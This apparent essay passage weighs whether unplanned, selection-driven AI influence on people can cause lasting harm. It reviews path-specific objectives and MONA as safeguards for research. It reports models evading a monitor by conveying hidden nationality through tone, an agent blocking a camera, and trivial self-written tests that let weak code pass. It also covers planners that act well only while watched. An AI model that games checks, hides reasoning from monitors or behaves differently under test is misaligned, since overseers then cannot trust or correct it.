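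Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. The harm may be serious, but the system doesn't try to take over other infrastructure or prevent engineers from replacing it. It can only do harm with the power it already has, so he doubts that the problem would threaten everyone before people noticed, contained and corrected it. A planner with a bad objective has a reason to seek more power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective.

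Two of Carlsmith's examples complicate the argument. In a game of hide-and-seek, OpenAI's agents learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning this involved, so trial and error alone may produce something like a pursuit of resources. He also describes how several systems, none of which plans by itself, could together plan for and run a company, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third predicting whether people would consider a plan ethical.

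The argument holds for influence on people only if blind selection needs many trials, its harms appear early, and people can correct them.

### Whether blind selection has enough trials

Carlsmith thinks planning is especially useful in complex, unfamiliar situations that offer few opportunities for trial and error. Seizing control of a government is one such situation. No outer loop can run a million attempts and keep the best version, so selection on results can't have taught a system the whole sequence. The premise that an optimizer must model its own effects on the world to cause dangerous outcomes is therefore convincing for harms of this kind.

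This argument is less convincing for harms made up of many small influences. A platform with 200 million users can try a change on 1% of them and get two million trials at once, and each trial needs to change one person only slightly. Learned simulators can supply more trials without involving anyone. Uncredited influence needs no trials, because no process has to discover that it is useful.

Small influences add up to a large one only if they point in the same direction. Separate platforms might do this without coordinating, since many of the same people supply their scores. But in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, less divisive rankings reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X. The reward for divisive content therefore seems to differ between platforms, so some of their effects may cancel out.

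### Whether the harms show early

A system that learns by trial and error has to do some harm before it can learn that harm is rewarded, and someone may notice, whereas a planner can behave well until it expects misbehaviour to succeed. Carlsmith calls misbehaviour by weaker systems "warning shots", and he expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will detect.

But a harm can occur early without anyone recognising it. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users did about as well as the original on standard tests. Training against an imperfect detector can make the problem worse by favouring whatever the detector misses. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Like the bacteria, a system under selection can become hard to monitor without planning to.

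Slow harms are harder still to act on, even when the cause, like greenhouse gases, has no plan to resist correction. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He uses this to argue that warnings about power-seeking AI may not be enough. He also notes that AI's harms could be more immediate and easier to attribute than those of climate change. Harm from a feed may be neither, which would make it more like climate change than like the risk he has in mind.

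### Whether people can correct them

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues list what developers need to fix a system that has misbehaved. Someone must be able to tell that the behaviour is bad. The developers must be able to design a fix that doesn't break the system, and to replace the old version before serious damage occurs. OpenAI did all of this with the GPT-4o update in less than a week.

Feeds are more difficult because even specialists disagree about how much harm they do. Replacing a feed may also leave its users unchanged. The political views of people who already used X's algorithm didn't measurably change when researchers switched it off for them.

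People may also come to prefer the system as it is. In the headline example, the reader is at first more likely to click on headline A than on B. After seeing B five times, the reader clicks on B with probability 0.8 and on A with probability 0.5. If the company then tests a return to A, it loses 0.3 clicks per showing on average, and the reader may complain. The company and the reader now both have a reason to keep the recommender as it is, even though it does nothing to protect itself.

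These replies make it plausible that unplanned influence could cause large and lasting harm, but not that it could permanently disempower people. A reader who has come to prefer B can change their mind later, and people who never used the site can argue for a change. Carlsmith's planner would try to prevent both. Unplanned influence would have the same result only if it weakened the desire for change in nearly everyone who could bring change about, and none of the cases comes close to showing that.

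### Removing the reward for influence

The right safeguards depend on which systems are dangerous. If only planners can cause a catastrophe, researchers can concentrate on detecting plans and limiting what planners can do. If selection can cause one too, developers also have to change what they reward, even in systems that don't plan.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose path-specific objectives for parts of the world that they call delicate. A delicate state is one for which it is hard to write a suitable reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. A user's preferences are an example. The method scores an action by the reward it would bring if it affected everything except the delicate state:

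score of action a = expected reward after a, with the delicate state as it would have been under a default action.

Designers can estimate that state by simulating a harmless default policy, applying a rule for how the state usually develops, or freezing the state at its starting value. Everitt and colleagues' model of the original user is an example of the last method.

Suppose the designers of the headline site score headlines as if the reader's tastes stayed at their starting values. Ten showings of B then count for 3.0 clicks and ten of A for 5.0, so the recommender chooses A and gives up the 6.5 clicks that B would really have earned. In the variant where showing A also makes the reader like it more, the recommender still chooses A and so still changes the reader's tastes, even though the method has removed the reward for doing so.

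In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective gets no credit for moving the person, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. When the researchers made one action in ten random, this agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

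They also reran the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, but the outer loop now compared recommenders by how they would have scored if their recommendations had not affected readers' interests. Interests drifted less than under the ordinary outer loop, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The original drift might have come only from better prediction, and this experiment comes close to the one needed to find out. Since drift fell without a loss of accuracy, the ordinary outer loop had probably been rewarding some of the drift. The test isn't perfect, because the mix of readers could still change.

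Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, so no change to the reward could have eliminated it. The same limit applies when a feed shows radicalising articles because they get immediate clicks.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the causal path in Everitt and colleagues' criterion is also necessary for intention. Cutting every such path therefore rules out intention in this sense, though not accidental harm. In practice, designers must decide which states are delicate, draw the right causal diagram and estimate what people would have been like otherwise. Beyond a single step, designers can't get that estimate from ordinary experiments without further assumptions, so they must rely on a simulation.

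### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, doesn't require designers to name a delicate state. Instead of crediting an action with later rewards, MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval.

The overseer predicts an action's consequences but gives the approval without seeing what actually follows. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the system then has no incentive to control any later state or reward, but it does have an incentive to control the approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is.

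On the headline site, an editor could tell whether B was a column on chamber music that readers would come to value or a conspiracy theory, which the click totals don't show. If B were the column, the editor could give it an approval of 0.4 on the first morning, and it would score 0.7 against A's 0.5. If B were the conspiracy theory, the editor would give it no approval and A would win.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, none of which involved influencing real people. In two of them, they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

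In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the first step depended only on whether the tests were correct. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests and poor programs that passed them. Models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. The monitor's average penalty was below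 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model performed about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone.

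The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

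The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model that read the rewritten application. The hidden use of nationality came back because the first model learned to influence the copy's decisions.

MONA addresses only strategies that need more than one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. It therefore wouldn't have helped with the simulated therapy chatbot, whose conversations lasted one turn. It could have helped in the advice setting, where the first reply got credit for a rating that came after the user had acted. MONA also makes a system unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2025 the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems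 of the time.

A company could also undo MONA's protection without changing the training. If it trains several versions and keeps the one with the most clicks after three months, that selection is an outer loop that rewards changes in users. Path-specific scores can be applied to such a loop, as they were in the simulated news site.

### Which safeguards reach which influence

| Safeguard | Uncredited influence | Credited influence | Planned influence |
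|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | No | Yes, for states the designers name | Only if the plan serves the training reward |
| MONA | No | Yes, if the reward comes at a later step | As for credited influence, but the system may deceive the approver |
| Penalty on preference shift | Yes, if a model predicts the shift | Yes, if a model predicts the shift | In part, since a planner may exploit the model's errors |
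| Filter on training conversations | In part | In part, since selection favours what it misses | In part |
| Test by changed response | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on tools and internet access | Little | Little | Yes, for actions that need them |
| Measurement of effects on people | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the system behaves differently during the test |

Changes to the reward are less reliable against planned influence because a language model can get its goals from elsewhere. The Mythos 5 agent, for example, was trying to solve a puzzle its testers had set. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly point out that MONA removes an incentive that training would have created for a strategy, but a model with a character of its own might still pursue that strategy.

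Limits on access might have stopped the agent from emailing strangers, but they work less well for a feed or a chatbot, which influences people by doing what its owner deployed it to do.

Measuring effects on people works for every kind of influence, whatever its cause. If a company randomly assigns people to two versions of a system and later finds that one group trusts others less, the system has changed them, whether as a side effect, through selection or by design. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that choosing a recommender also means choosing how to influence its users. They want designers to estimate that influence before release, using a model trained on past interactions, and to investigate any shift that differs greatly from those they consider safe.

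Averages can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a chatbot changes 2% of its users by one standard deviation and leaves the rest alone. The average change is 0.02 standard deviations, and by the usual statistical standards a company would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. If the company could identify the susceptible users and study only them, 16 in each group would be enough. The notes that let a chatbot target such users could also help its developers check on them.

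A planner with strategic awareness might recognise a trial and behave well until it ended, so operators would have to keep measuring after release. Measurement also detects harm only after some people have suffered it. That is acceptable for a ranking change that the company can reverse, but not for a plan that has to succeed only once.
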